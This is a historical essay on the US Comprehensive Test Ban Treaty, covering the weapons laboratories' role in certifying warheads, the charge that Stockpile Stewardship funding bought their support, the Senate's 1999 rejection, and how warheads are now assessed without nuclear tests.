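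Each year, the laboratory directors would report on the weapons. The secretaries of defense and energy would receive advice from the directors, the head of Strategic Command and the Nuclear Weapons Council, a joint body of the two departments. If the secretaries concluded they could no longer certify the safety or reliability of a weapon they considered critical, they would tell the president. He would then consult Congress and could use the treaty's "supreme national interests" clause, which lets a country withdraw if its security is in danger.

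Under this procedure the directors could advise but not order a test, and Clinton promised only that he "would be prepared" to withdraw. He also could not bind later presidents, as Senator Joseph Biden pointed out in 1999. But a secretary of energy could hardly certify a warhead after the head of the laboratory that designed it had refused to. The Los Alamos Study Group, which campaigned against the programme, argued in 1996 that Clinton had essentially given the two secretaries the power to call for tests, and stressed the directors' part in the annual certification.

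Hecker thought the clause would be extremely difficult to use, and knew that zero yield meant the end of testing. But even if no president ever withdrew, the annual question gave the directors a chance to warn the government about the state of its weapons. It also gave them some leverage over their budgets, because a government that underfunded the programme risked hearing that the laboratories could no longer vouch for a warhead. That October, Reis told more than 350 Livermore employees that the "awesome responsibility" for these decisions was back "where it belongs--with the labs", Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory reported the following year.

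### Three laboratories and the money

With no new warheads to design, the government no longer had an obvious need for two design laboratories. In May 1994 Clinton ordered a review of the laboratories run by DOE, the Department of Defense and NASA, which together cost about $15 billion a year. The American Institute of Physics report *All Three DOE Nuclear Weapons Labs Win Support of President* (1995) says that the reviewers found experts divided over how many weapons laboratories the country should have. The University of California ran both Los Alamos and Livermore, so it was not a neutral adviser. Its advisory panel recommended keeping all three weapons laboratories for about ten years, because the science of maintaining weapons without tests was still immature.

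The Pentagon gave O'Leary a stronger argument for keeping Livermore open. She said the Pentagon was not comfortable without an independent review of the weapons "apart from Los Alamos", which Livermore would provide. Designers could no longer use nuclear tests to find out whether they were wrong, so a rival group of designers was the best remaining check. The end of testing had always seemed a particular threat to Livermore, but it was now the main reason to keep the laboratory.

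On 25 September 1995, six weeks after announcing the treaty decision, Clinton (1995) declared in *Statement on the Future of Federal Laboratories* that the "continued vitality" of all three weapons laboratories was essential. He said that their weapons work would need stable, bipartisan funding, and he ruled out "senseless closures". He also said that the directors' assurances had enabled him to choose a zero-yield treaty, so the president himself presented both halves of the exchange in one statement.

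He had made the commitments to the laboratories over two years, and they were not equally firm:

| What the laboratories received | When | What it depended on |
|---|---|---|
| An order to preserve their core skills, including weapons design | Fiscal year 1994 | An act of Congress |
| New experimental facilities and supercomputers | From November 1993 | A presidential directive, and money from Congress each year |
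| $4 billion to $5 billion a year for ten years | Planned in 1993 | Annual budgets |
| An annual judgement on every weapon, and the withdrawal clause | August 1995 | Presidential policy |
| A promise to keep all three open | September 1995 | Presidential policy |

In return, the directors agreed that the government could reasonably try to maintain the arsenal without tests. Their agreement mattered because, as Hecker said, many people could give a president the diplomatic case for a ban, but only the three directors could say whether a ban would harm the weapons. They did not promise to campaign for the treaty, and they could change their minds in any later year, whereas the government would find it hard to take back the new buildings.

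Clinton had approved the programme almost two years before he asked for the directors' support on zero yield. This order of events does not support the simplest version of the charge in *The Stockpile Stewardship Charade* (Mello, Lichterman and Weida, 1999) that the money was a "political payoff". But much of the money was still only planned in August 1995, and Hecker describes how Reis used the treaty to secure it. Reis argued that if the politicians wanted both a test ban and reliable bombs, they would have to pay for them. He took the directors to Congress and the White House budget office, where Hecker spent "many, many days" making the case.

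Making that case meant continuing to stress the risks. In its 1996 account, Livermore said that nearly half of the weapon types introduced since 1970 had needed nuclear tests after development to check for or fix a problem, and that in some cases there was no adequate substitute for testing. JASON had reviewed the same history and attributed the problems to poor design work that the laboratories had since corrected. Livermore's warning was consistent with what Hecker had told Shalikashvili, but much less reassuring than what Clinton had told the public.

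Clinton signed the CTBT in September 1996 and sent it to the Senate a year later. Reis (1997) gave senators a more definite price that October, saying the administration had committed itself to about $4.5 billion for Stockpile Stewardship in fiscal year 1999, as the baseline for later years. The figure did not include the cost of a new source of tritium for the warheads.

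## The payoff charge and the Senate's rejection of the treaty, 1996–1999

Critics accused the government of buying off the laboratories months before Clinton sent the treaty to the Senate in September 1997. That March, Goodwin (1997) reported in *Without Explosions to Test the Aging Nuclear Arsenal* that the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that also worked on arms control, considered Stockpile Stewardship an expensive political payoff to the laboratories' scientists for accepting the test ban. Frank von Hippel, who had argued against further tests in O'Leary's 1993 meetings, called the programme gold-plated. He told Goodwin it was "not so much preserving the stockpile as preserving the weapons-designer community".

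James Kitfield reported in Government Executive in 1998 that some senior military officers, who had no enthusiasm for the treaty, had also privately feared that the promise of new machines and bigger budgets was pushing the laboratories into endorsing a risky plan. A senior nuclear scientist told him that some of the officers believed "the labs had been bought off". Kitfield himself described the new facilities as virtually a quid pro quo for the laboratories' commitment.

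Greg Mello, Andrew Lichterman and William Weida made the fullest case for the payoff charge in 1999. They argued that when testing stopped, the laboratories could either convert to civilian work, with uncertain prospects, or find a new justification for their old work. By this account, the laboratories, DOE and their supporters in Congress chose the second course and invented technical challenges that had little to do with looking after warheads. The laboratories could have undercut the treaty, as they had undercut earlier ones, so the administration promised them and the production plants $4.5 billion a year for ten years. "Their acquiescence was bought behind closed doors", Mello and his colleagues wrote.

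The budget figures fit this account. The laboratories' budgets had been falling for eight years before the agreement reversed the decline. Congress provided $3.2 billion for nuclear weapons activities in fiscal year 1995, the lowest amount since the Cold War, and DOE asked for $4.53 billion for fiscal year 2000. An insider quoted by Mello and colleagues said DOE also brought in the production plants because the laboratories "could not pull the train" by themselves. The plants were in other states, whose members of Congress could help protect the budget.

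Some supporters of the ban kept their doubts about the programme quiet. Von Hippel, who had served on a DOE panel that reviewed the National Ignition Facility, Livermore's giant laser, told Goodwin that some members were worried about the project but took no strong stand because they feared opposing it might damage the chance of a zero-yield treaty. A Democratic Senate aide told one of the three critics that the laser and the Nevada Test Site should get no money, but that the senator was "not going to get in the way of the CTBT". These accounts are good evidence that people who wanted the treaty saw the programme as something they had to accept to get it, but weaker evidence about the directors, who took part in neither conversation.

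Disarmament campaigners also objected that the money would preserve the ability to design new weapons. In *Laboratory Testing in a Test Ban/Non-Proliferation Regime*, Veiluva, Burroughs and colleagues (1995) argued that this defeated the purpose of a test ban, and they questioned how reliable warheads needed to be. They wrote that a country that only wants to be able to retaliate needs a reasonable chance that its warheads will explode, whereas exact yields matter mainly for destroying an enemy's weapons in a first strike. If they were right, much of the confidence the laboratories were trying to preserve was unnecessary.

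### Cheaper ways to maintain the arsenal

Mello and two colleagues wanted to replace most of the programme with "curatorship", in which technicians would inspect the warheads and replace ageing parts with new ones of the same design, made by the original processes wherever possible. This was close to what Norris Bradbury, Carson Mark and Richard Garwin had recommended to Carter in 1978. Mello and his colleagues argued that replacing a cracked component would give at least as much confidence as any computer analysis of it, and that the computers used to design the existing warheads would by then have cost perhaps $10,000.

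They estimated that curatorship would save about $2.6 billion a year, or 57% of the budget request for 2000. Also cutting the arsenal to between 350 and 1,000 warheads would raise the saving only to $2.8 billion. By their figures, the cost depended much more on how much research the laboratories did than on how many weapons they maintained.

The Congressional Budget Office, which analyses spending for Congress and does not make recommendations, had reached a much less dramatic result two years earlier. Its paper *Preserving the Nuclear Weapons Stockpile Under a Comprehensive Test Ban* (Mosher, 1997) put the cost of DOE's plan at about $61 billion from 1997 to 2010 and compared the plan with four alternatives.

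| Alternative | Main changes | Saving to DOE, 1997–2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Larger arsenal | Keep about 8,500 long-range warheads instead of 3,500 | None; costs $1.5 billion more |
| Deep cuts | Keep about 1,000 long-range warheads | $6.5 billion |
| Same approach for less | Move much of the work to one design laboratory, stop activity at the Nevada Test Site and make tritium in a commercial reactor | $8.4 billion |
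| Minimal stewardship | Consolidate the laboratories, close the Nevada site, cancel all but one of the new experimental facilities, and inspect and replace more parts | $3.3 billion |

Most of the $8.4 billion in savings came from making tritium in a commercial reactor instead of building a particle accelerator. Partly merging the two design laboratories would have saved only $190 million a year. Minimal stewardship, the option nearest to curatorship, would have saved about 5% of the total because it kept the accelerator and made twice as many replacement parts. With a commercial reactor, it would still have saved only about a seventh.

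The gap between 57% and these figures probably reflects how much of the laboratories' existing research each plan would have cut. Mello and colleagues wanted to keep only a relatively small scientific staff. Mosher's calculation suggests that the new machines were a modest part of the bargain. Most of the money maintained the existing workforce and factories while the arsenal shrank from about 21,000 active warheads in 1990 to about 10,000.

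Whether this funding exceeded Cold War levels depends on the year and on what the total includes. Mosher found that $4 billion a year was slightly below average Cold War spending on similar work, adjusted for inflation. Mello and colleagues also put the Cold War average at about $4 billion, but their figure included waste management, so the later request of $4.53 billion was a substantial increase.

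### Why the programme's defenders wanted more than replacement parts

The main technical reply was that exact replacement would not always be possible. Goodwin reports that JASON found rebuilding old warheads necessary but insufficient, since the government would also need research to anticipate how the weapons aged. Siegfried Hecker, like Batzel 20 years earlier, thought that factories could no longer make some parts exactly as before. In a letter of September 1997, reproduced in the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *Safety and Reliability of the U.S. Nuclear Deterrent* (1997), he argued that the laboratories therefore had to be able to predict how a different material would behave.

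This is a strong answer to curatorship, because even curatorship's supporters proposed using the original processes only "wherever possible". Opponents of minimal stewardship added that a laboratory that understood less was more likely to find a problem it could not assess, lose confidence in a warhead and ask for a test. A cheaper programme might therefore have endangered the ban. But the need for research did not establish how much was enough, and JASON had endorsed the programme without estimating its cost.

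A second reply concerned the laboratories' scientists. Hugh Gusterson, an anthropologist who did fieldwork among Livermore's scientists in the late 1980s, argued in his book *Nuclear Rites* (1996) that a nuclear test was a ritual as well as an experiment. In his account, young scientists became full members of the community by putting a device through their colleagues' criticism and then exploding it. A result that matched the prediction also gave them a sense of control over a frightening technology.

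George Miller, who had led Livermore's defence of testing in 1987, told Kitfield that "careers were made and broken at the test site" and that the end of the Cold War had removed the laboratory's whole system of rewards. By 1998 the country had fewer than 100 weapon designers. Bruce Tarter, Livermore's director, wanted the new facilities partly so that scientists would again have "an arena in which they can fail". Without them, he thought, the laboratories were certain to fool themselves about how much they knew.

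Hecker's letter described what had happened at Los Alamos when testing stopped before its replacement was ready. By August 1995 the laboratory had gone almost three years without a test, its budgets had dropped steeply, and some of its best people had left the weapons programme or were preparing to leave. Two years later, he wrote, the excitement was back and the best people were joining. The programme he was praising funded his laboratory, but losing its best scientists was a real problem for anyone who planned to rely on their judgement.

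Tarter's plans for the National Ignition Facility partly support von Hippel's description. About 85% of the facility's experiments would concern weapons physics, but only half of those would address specific questions about weapons. The other half would try to ignite fusion fuel, largely to test the scientists' skill at prediction. Von Hippel saw retaining the weapons designers and preserving the stockpile as different goals, whereas Tarter and Hecker thought that retaining the designers was the way to preserve the stockpile.

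The directors also attached conditions to their support. Hecker wrote that if the government interpreted "zero yield" strictly enough to forbid laser fusion or subcritical experiments, his approach "falls apart. We could not live with that." Tarter wanted the country either to keep a second type of warhead for every missile and bomber or to be genuinely willing to withdraw from the treaty. Some of these conditions also protected the laboratories' work, but they were specific enough for a director to invoke later against the government, which makes the agreement look less like a simple payoff. Officials told Kitfield that the original estimate had been about $6 billion a year, so the laboratories did not get everything they asked for.

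### Senator Kyl's questions

Jon Kyl, an Arizona Republican who opposed the treaty, sent the directors of Los Alamos and Livermore 21 questions in 1997. In one, he asked why each laboratory had changed its long-held view that testing was essential.

Both directors replied that their position had not really changed. Hecker wrote that, on purely technical grounds, testing was still the most effective way to ensure the weapons were safe and reliable, but that once the president had decided to stop, the laboratory's duty was to do the best job it could without tests. Tarter wrote that Livermore's mission had changed instead. The laboratory no longer had to design new warheads, which he doubted anyone could certify without testing, and was now maintaining existing ones that his predecessors had tested well. He also cited better computers and advances in weapons science in the decade before testing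 stopped.

Hecker said that confidence in the stockpile had "decreased somewhat" since 1992, although he still considered it high enough to certify the weapons. He thought one or two tests a year would help check the new tools, and ten kilotons would be enough in most cases. Tarter put the minimum useful yield for checking performance at 500 tons. But both warned against substituting occasional tests for the research programme. Hecker thought that would leave the laboratories relying on a few results they didn't understand well enough to apply to new problems.

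Victor Reis, who ran the programme, was more positive, telling senators that he had as much confidence in the weapons as in 1993, or perhaps more. He was explaining the programme's results, while Hecker was comparing it with what would be possible if his laboratory could still test.

The Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs published the directors' letters with the record of a hearing on 27 October 1997. Senator Thad Cochran, who chaired the hearing, said that his staff had interviewed senior officials at the three laboratories and DOE, and that nearly all of them would have preferred to delay joining the treaty until Stockpile Stewardship was more mature. One had told the staff that nobody could guarantee the programme would work and that it was "just the best we can do".

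James Schlesinger, who as Carter's energy secretary had pressed for a shorter test ban, told the hearing that laboratory directors had for years called testing essential and that "suddenly that testimony has changed." He said it had changed because the government had asked the laboratories how best to preserve confidence in the weapons after deciding to stop testing, rather than how to get the most confidence in them. This matches Hecker's account of his conversations in 1995, although Hecker thought his answer had been consistent.

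Robert Barker, a former weapon designer who was then an assistant to Livermore's director, went further and recommended a return to testing. Senator Carl Levin, a Democrat who supported the treaty, replied that nobody disputed that tests would increase confidence, and asked whether confidence was adequate without them. Much of the later debate depended on this distinction, because the directors could say that tests would be better and still certify the weapons.

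Two days later another Senate subcommittee examined the cost. Congress had just provided about $4.2 billion for fiscal year 1998, roughly $200 million more than the administration had requested, but DOE had since concluded that it needed about $4.5 billion a year for ten years. Senator Harry Reid of Nevada accepted the explanation that the planners were still learning what the programme required, and said in a statement printed in the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1998) that they probably still had much to learn.

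The directors sounded more confident when Clinton visited Los Alamos in early February 1998. John Browne, who had succeeded Hecker, declared with Tarter and Paul Robinson of Sandia that they were confident Stockpile Stewardship would let the country keep its deterrent without tests. The White House Working Group on the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (1998) publicised the declaration, which contained no condition about money or time, in *Lab Directors affirm*. A few months later Tarter told Kitfield that his final advice to General Shalikashvili in 1995 had been that the programme had "a better than even chance" of working. The two statements are compatible, but a senator who heard both could reasonably wonder which to rely on.

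### The hearing of October 1999

The treaty remained in the Senate for two years without a vote. Jesse Helms, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, opposed it and had told Clinton that it was a very low priority for the committee. In the autumn of 1999, the senators agreed unanimously to debate it for 14 hours and vote within days. The Armed Services Committee quickly arranged three days of hearings.

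The directors appeared on 7 October with Bill Richardson, the energy secretary. A second panel included Barker, Sidney Drell and John Foster, the former Livermore director who had testified against the 1963 treaty (Senate Committee on Armed Services, 1999).

Senator John Warner, the committee's chairman, asked when Stockpile Stewardship would be ready. The directors were reluctant to give a date, and one said they could not predict when they would know everything they needed. Pressed for a best estimate, Browne said the laboratories would be in the best position between 2005 and 2010, and Tarter agreed. Robinson guessed 10 to 20 years.

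Levin then asked whether the directors were "on board". Senator Joseph Biden read the exchange aloud in the Senate on 8 October (Congressional Record, 1999). Robinson said he would accept Stockpile Stewardship as a substitute for the nuclear tests used to certify weapons. Tarter first said that he could testify only about the programme and that the treaty was the senators' job. Levin then asked if he would rely on the programme, provided the country could resume testing under Safeguard F, and Tarter said yes. Browne also said yes, provided the government supplied "sustained resources" and Safeguard F was in place.

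Accounts of the hearing differed widely. *Stockpile Stewardship Tests Weapons By Computer, Not Explosions* (Ellis, 1999), a report for a government news service, described Richardson and the laboratory scientists as being on one side and the treaty's Republican opponents on the other. The New York Times ran the headline "Experts Say Test Ban Could Impair Nuclear Arms Safety".

The directors issued a joint statement the next day. They said there could never be a guarantee that the weapons would stay safe and reliable indefinitely without tests, but they were confident that a "fully supported and sustained" programme would be enough. The declaration of February 1998 had included neither the warning about guarantees nor the condition about support. The directors had also just certified the stockpile for the fourth year running.

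### How opponents used the doubts

Senator Jeff Sessions, an Alabama Republican, argued that the directors had voiced support only after a good deal of pressure. He pointed out that they worked for the president and had testified beside the energy secretary, implying that their doubts were more credible than their support. Biden answered that such respected scientists would not alter their testimony to suit the president. He believed their reservations were mainly about whether Congress would pay for the programme and whether the country would really use Safeguard F.

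Warner warned that the country might go eight to ten years or longer without either nuclear tests or a complete replacement for them, and he called the hope for Stockpile Stewardship "almost a dream". Biden replied that the programme was already working. The laboratories had used it to solve problems that would once have required tests, as Hecker had written to Kyl. The directors' evidence supported Biden on the weapons as they were in 1999, but it did not settle Warner's question about older weapons and less experienced designers.

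The two senators also disagreed about the burden of proof. Warner said the Senate should not approve the treaty while there was reasonable doubt that it served the national interest. No honest laboratory director could have met that standard, because the programme was an attempt to do something new and its most important tools did not yet exist.

Helms relied more on the laboratories' old testimony than on their new doubts. He told the Senate that a third of all weapon designs since 1958 had needed tests after deployment, which matches the count in the 1987 report by Miller and his Livermore colleagues. Tarter, Livermore's director, had submitted that report for the record of the 1997 hearing, so the hearing volume contained both the laboratory's most detailed argument for testing and his own optimism about doing without it.

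Six former secretaries of defense used the one-third figure in a joint letter, printed with Warner's remarks in the Congressional Record (1999) for 6 October. They wrote that Stockpile Stewardship would probably slow the loss of confidence but could not prevent it. As a warning about untested equipment, they recalled that American torpedo aircraft had not damaged any Japanese ships at the Battle of Midway.

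General John Vessey, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs, objected to the aim of Stockpile Stewardship, so better testimony from the directors that it would work would not have won him over. He wrote to Warner that the country needed new nuclear weapons, and complained that after 20 years and about $100 billion, a completely successful programme would leave the country with restored weapons of old design.

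### Why the treaty lost

On 13 October 1999 the Senate rejected the treaty, with 48 senators in favour and 51 against. It needed 67 votes. Only four Republicans supported it, and Robert Byrd, a West Virginia Democrat, voted "present".

The directors' reservations were probably not the main cause of the treaty's defeat, since Democrats and Republicans had heard the same testimony but split almost perfectly along party lines. *Albright's Opening Remarks Before Senate Panel* (1999), from the State Department's International Information Programs, mentions reports that some Republicans wanted to defeat one of Clinton's main foreign policy goals and that some Democrats saw a chance to blame them for it. But partisanship does not explain all of the opposition, because the opponents included people outside the Senate who had long-standing objections.

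The schedule made it harder to win over doubtful senators. Biden complained that he could not remember another treaty vote without a significant report from the responsible committee. Byrd wanted more time and said he had reached the chamber too late to object to the schedule. Senator James Inhofe, an Oklahoma Republican, answered that the Senate had had the treaty for two years and that any Democrat could have blocked the schedule. He also quoted Clinton and Madeleine Albright, the secretary of state, demanding a prompt vote.

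When it became clear that the treaty would lose, Helms and other Republicans offered to postpone the vote if Clinton asked in writing for the treaty to be withdrawn and not considered again during his presidency. Clinton refused. Accepting would have meant admitting defeat, and by then the Republicans had little reason to offer better terms.

Doubts about verification were more substantial. Secretary of Defense William Cohen confirmed that the United States would be unable to detect very small tests. Tarter had told Kyl that the planned international network should identify explosions of about a kiloton or more with high confidence, if nobody tried to hide them. Warner added that 30 countries would have to approve an inspection, and that the intelligence agencies had decided their 1997 assessment needed updating. A senator could have voted against the treaty for these reasons even if the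 directors had given a perfect guarantee about American weapons.

Reis offered a different explanation in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Decline of the Nuclear Stockpile* (2000). He thought the treaty lost because it and the safeguards "were never debated as a single package". Events in 1963 give his view some support. Kennedy had promised the safeguards in writing two weeks before the Senate voted that year, while in 1999 the directors were still explaining their conditions less than a week before the vote.

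Reis had designed the programme, so he was inclined to think that senators would have approved the treaty if they had understood it. The treaty fell a long way short, by nineteen votes, and the safeguards did not address verification. The directors' hedges probably mattered most to uncommitted Republicans, because the hedges gave them a respectable technical reason to vote with their party.

International Information Programs reports that opponents of the treaty still publicly supported the moratorium on testing, and Warner saw "no technical urgency" to resume it. He and the directors agreed on that point, but he objected to making a permanent commitment before anyone knew whether the replacement for testing would work.

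### Was the support bought?

The order of the main events gives some evidence about the payoff charge.

| Date | Money for the weapons programme | The directors' position |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1992 | Budgets falling and no replacement for testing | Hecker tells his staff to prepare to manage without tests, but the laboratories want the 15 that the law still permits |
| August 1995 | $3.2 billion for the year, with $4 billion to $5 billion planned | They will try to do without tests but cannot guarantee success |
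| September 1997 | About $4.2 billion for the coming year | Testing is the best method, but the programme can work if Congress supports it |
| February 1998 | $4.5 billion a year now the official estimate | They are confident |
| October 1999 | $4.53 billion requested; the House has tried to cut $600 million | They accept the programme as a substitute, with money and Safeguard F as conditions |

The directors accepted the ban when their budgets were near their lowest. If the government bought their agreement, it used a promise of future funding, which the directors then had to defend every year. Their public support was firmest after the money had begun to arrive, which fits the charge that they were paid off. But their audience could explain the difference in tone equally well. In February 1998 they were hosting a president who wanted a treaty, while in 1997 and 1999 they were answering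 senators who had asked about risks.

If the laboratories opposed a test ban out of institutional interest, their opposition should have softened when the government offered other work on a similar scale, and it did. Hecker's answer to Kyl comes closest to direct evidence of this motive. Asked why Los Alamos had changed its view, he began with technical reasons and the president's decision, but then described falling budgets, departing staff and the recovery that Stockpile Stewardship had brought. Tarter also admitted to Kitfield that the directors could not imagine a political debate that would end in a return to frequent testing. Opposing the treaty would therefore have risked the new programme with little hope of restoring the old testing programme.

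The technical explanation, that better tools changed the directors' minds, fits the timing less well. The directors accepted the ban in 1995, at least ten years before they expected the main tools to be ready. They could reply that well-tested weapons and experienced designers would be enough until then, and JASON, whose members did not depend on the laboratories' budgets, had expressed high confidence in the same weapons. The directors had also stopped asking for new warheads, which had always been the strongest technical reason to test.

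The end of the Soviet threat helps to explain why nobody needed those new warheads. It cannot be the whole explanation, because Hecker wrote that Los Alamos still favoured the 15 remaining tests after the Soviet Union had dissolved. Obedience to the president cannot be the whole explanation either, since earlier directors had worked hard to change the minds of Eisenhower and Carter.

The condition that the directors repeated most often, steady funding, is the least useful for judging their motives. A director would have insisted on it whether he cared only about the laboratory's budget or sincerely believed that the weapons would become unreliable without the research. Barker's testimony is more informative because it shows that the money did not stop everyone at Livermore from telling the Senate that the country should resume testing, even though the laboratory gained a great deal from Stockpile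 Stewardship.

The evidence best supports a narrower charge than the one Mello and colleagues made. The programme gave the directors a strong reason not to block the treaty, and officials and supporters of the ban understood this. The directors still had doubts, which they repeated whenever a senator asked, and they did not campaign for the treaty. Whether they would have accepted the ban without the programme is not known, because Clinton never tried to end testing without offering the laboratories something in return.

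## How weapons are certified without tests, and how well it has worked

In October 1999 the laboratory directors agreed to rely on a Stockpile Stewardship programme that was still unfinished. The last American nuclear test was 34 years ago, and the laboratories have worked on ageing warheads long enough for us to compare the results with the promises.

### From inspection to the annual assessment

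Each year, technicians take a few warheads of each type out of the stockpile, dismantle them and look for cracks, corrosion and other changes. The laboratories then measure how the old materials differ from new ones. Aged high explosive is straightforward to test, because scientists can set off a piece and record how it performs. They study other changes through scaled-down experiments or by comparing old and new samples.

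It is harder to work out whether a change would affect the nuclear explosion. No permitted experiment reproduces the whole explosion, so scientists study parts of it separately and combine the results in computer models. They check the models against these experiments and measurements from past nuclear tests. A model that cannot reproduce the yield of a device exploded in 1975 is a poor guide to how a similar warhead would perform after 40 years in storage.

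In the testing era, designers often had to adjust their computer programs to match test results. Goodwin and Juzaitis (2006), in *National Certification Methodology for the Nuclear Weapons Stockpile*, explain that designers did this with "ad-hoc multipliers" and that the programs worked best for designs that fell between two tested ones. If a program predicted a yield 20% too high, for example, a designer could adjust an input until the answer was right without discovering why it had been wrong. The adjusted program might then work well for a nearly identical device but fail for one whose plutonium had aged.

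One such puzzle arose in the 1960s, when Livermore applied its first two-dimensional programs to nuclear tests and energy seemed to disappear, in violation of a basic law of physics. Miller (2025) writes in *Stockpile Stewardship and Nuclear Testing* that scientists solved the problem decades later, after testing ended, through better theory, simulation and experiments. He adds that the newest programs can match the tests of broad categories of warhead, often without much readjustment, although no single approach yet reproduces all the tests.

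George Miller led Livermore's defence of testing in 1987 and helped plan the replacement for testing in 1993. He later ran the programme that built the laboratory's giant laser, and directed Livermore from 2006 until retiring in 2012. He knows the secret evidence as well as anyone, but he is also defending his own work.

In the annual assessment, the team responsible for a warhead presents its findings to its laboratory's director. The director also hears from scientists at the rival design laboratory and from an internal "red team", which can question anything the designers have done and run its own calculations. A separate panel of experts advises the head of Strategic Command. All these groups use the same data but reach their own conclusions about whether the country needs a nuclear test.

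So far every annual assessment has concluded that it does not. This is weaker evidence than it may appear, because laboratories that had overlooked a serious fault would have written the same favourable reports. Mark Schneider, who argued for renewed testing in a 2025 paper for the National Institute for Public Policy, called the process "quasi-political" and said that vested interests had developed at the laboratories. The head of Strategic Command has less reason to protect a research programme, and would have to depend on the weapons in a war. But Miller himself notes that the last extensive outside review was in 1999, and recommends another.

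### Margin and uncertainty

Since 2001 the laboratories have expressed part of their judgement as a ratio, M/U. M is the margin by which a component's expected performance exceeds the minimum it needs, and U is the total uncertainty about both figures. Experts go through the explosion stage by stage, list the ways each stage could fail and estimate the ratio for each one. Goodwin and Juzaitis, who were senior weapons managers at the two design laboratories, say every ratio must be well above 1.

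The National Academies illustrate the method with a detonator that needs 100 volts, give or take 5. Its firing system supplies 150 volts, give or take 10. The margin is 50 volts and the total uncertainty is 15 volts, so the ratio of margin to uncertainty (M/U) is 3.3. Engineers can measure these uncertainties by firing many detonators.

They cannot do that with a primary, so they have to estimate its uncertainties from models, old tests and expert judgement. The table applies the method to a primary that must yield at least six kilotons to ignite the secondary. All the numbers are invented.

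| Invented case | Expected yield | M | U | M/U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New warhead | 10 kilotons | 4 | 2 | 2.0 |
| After ageing | 9 kilotons | 3 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Aged, with fresher boost gas | 10 kilotons | 4 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| Aged, after new experiments | 9 kilotons | 3 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Aged, with an overlooked problem | 9 kilotons | 3 | 4 | 0.75 |

Ageing lowers the ratio of margin to uncertainty because the primary gives less yield and scientists are less sure what the yield will be. The laboratory can respond by improving the warhead or by learning more about it, and managers can use the ratio to compare the two options. They can also use it to decide when further research is no longer necessary, which is useful because critics suspect the programme of inventing work.

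The main weakness, shown in the last row, is that scientists can miss some of the uncertainty. If they miss 1.5 kilotons, they will report a ratio of 1.2 for a warhead whose true ratio is 0.75. Goodwin and Juzaitis call such "unknown unknowns" the most daunting problem and rely on red teams and outside reviewers to find them. They also expected a major surprise in the stockpile every few years.

The method took years to mature. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, said that NNSA needed to refine the method and manage it better. Around 2008 a senior manager at Sandia told the National Academies that quantifying uncertainty was still a goal rather than a reality. The Academies found the approach valuable, but warned that the ratio alone was not enough to certify a warhead. By then the directors had been vouching for the stockpile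 for more than a decade, and had done so without M/U for the first few years.

### X-rays, plutonium and computers

The Dual-Axis Radiographic Hydrodynamic Test facility (DARHT) at Los Alamos photographs the start of a primary's explosion. Scientists build a full-scale mock primary in which a metal that cannot sustain a chain reaction replaces the plutonium. The explosive puts the metal under so much pressure that it flows like a liquid. Two electron accelerators, set at right angles, produce X-ray flashes that record the shape of the imploding metal from two sides. Designers then compare the images with their predictions.

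DARHT was late and cost far more than first expected. In 1988 planners estimated that a simpler version would cost about $30 million. The first accelerator began operating in 1999 and the second in 2008. The total cost was about $350 million.

Substitute metals do not behave exactly like plutonium, so the laboratories also run subcritical experiments on plutonium itself in tunnels under the Nevada desert. The experiments began in 1997 and keep staff in practice at some of the work a nuclear test would require. They never had a single construction budget like DARHT's because they are a series of separate experiments in existing tunnels.

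Nevada still lacks a machine that can take detailed X-ray images of plutonium late in an implosion. NNSA is building one, an accelerator called Scorpius, but it is behind schedule. JASON's *Plutonium Aging* (2026), a short public summary of a secret study, urges the laboratories to begin these experiments before fiscal year 2030 if possible and by 2035 at the latest.

The computers are the clearest success. In 1993, planners wanted a machine that could perform 100 trillion calculations a second within ten years. Reis and colleagues report that the programme met its milestones and by 2016 had exceeded that speed by a factor of 200. It linked very large numbers of processors, a technique that was new and risky in 1993 but later became standard for supercomputers. Miller says the laboratories' computers have become ten million times more powerful in 30 years. Livermore's El Capitan, installed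 in 2024, cost about $600 million. Designers can now model a warhead in three dimensions, including the joints and fittings that attach it to a missile, which earlier programs had to leave out.

### The National Ignition Facility

Livermore's National Ignition Facility (NIF) is the largest and most disputed of the new facilities. Its 192 laser beams heat the inside of a small metal can, which fills with X-rays. The X-rays blast away the surface of a capsule about the size of a peppercorn, and the recoil crushes the hydrogen fuel inside until it begins to fuse. Because X-rays also compress a weapon's secondary, NIF lets designers study similar physics on a tiny scale. Its goal is ignition, which means that the fusion releases more energy than the lasers delivered.

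In 1997 DOE expected to finish NIF in 2003 for about $1.2 billion. It finished in 2009 for about $3.5 billion. The laboratory then missed its 30 September 2012 deadline for achieving ignition. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the laser's defenders stressed its value for maintaining warheads, but Richard Garwin, one of the dissenting weapons scientists of 1978, doubted that it would contribute much.

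The capsule collapsed less smoothly than the simulations had predicted. Reis and colleagues explain that uneven laser light and tiny imperfections distorted the implosion much more than expected. Even the plastic membrane that held the capsule in place, 110 billionths of a metre thick, caused a noticeable disturbance.

NIF achieved ignition on 5 December 2022, when its lasers delivered 2.05 megajoules and the capsule released about 3.1 (Kritcher, 2023, *Achieving target gain 1.5 in fusion experiments at the NIF*). The lasers drew at least 300 megajoules from the electricity supply, which matters for power stations but not for weapons research. NIF's best result so far came on 7 April 2025, when 2.08 megajoules of laser energy produced 8.6 megajoules of fusion energy.

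That shot repeated a design that had given only 5 megajoules earlier in the year. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Record-Breaking Fusion Experiments* (2026) attributes the increase in yield, about 70%, to a better-made target and better delivery of the laser energy. This recalls Batzel and Miller's warnings that small changes in a rebuilt warhead might matter. But NIF's capsules operate very close to the point of failure, while designers try to keep warheads well away from it.

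The laboratories have started to use ignition for weapons work. In June 2025 a Los Alamos team achieved ignition in a can with windows that let some of the X-rays out. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore achieve fusion ignition with groundbreaking approach* (2025) describes this as a way to expand stewardship experiments. Livermore has also used a fusion burst to help certify that the W87-1, a new missile warhead, could survive a hostile environment, according to *National Ignition Facility Update* (Brunton, 2026). Until 1992 the armed forces needed effects tests such as Diamond Sculls for such work.

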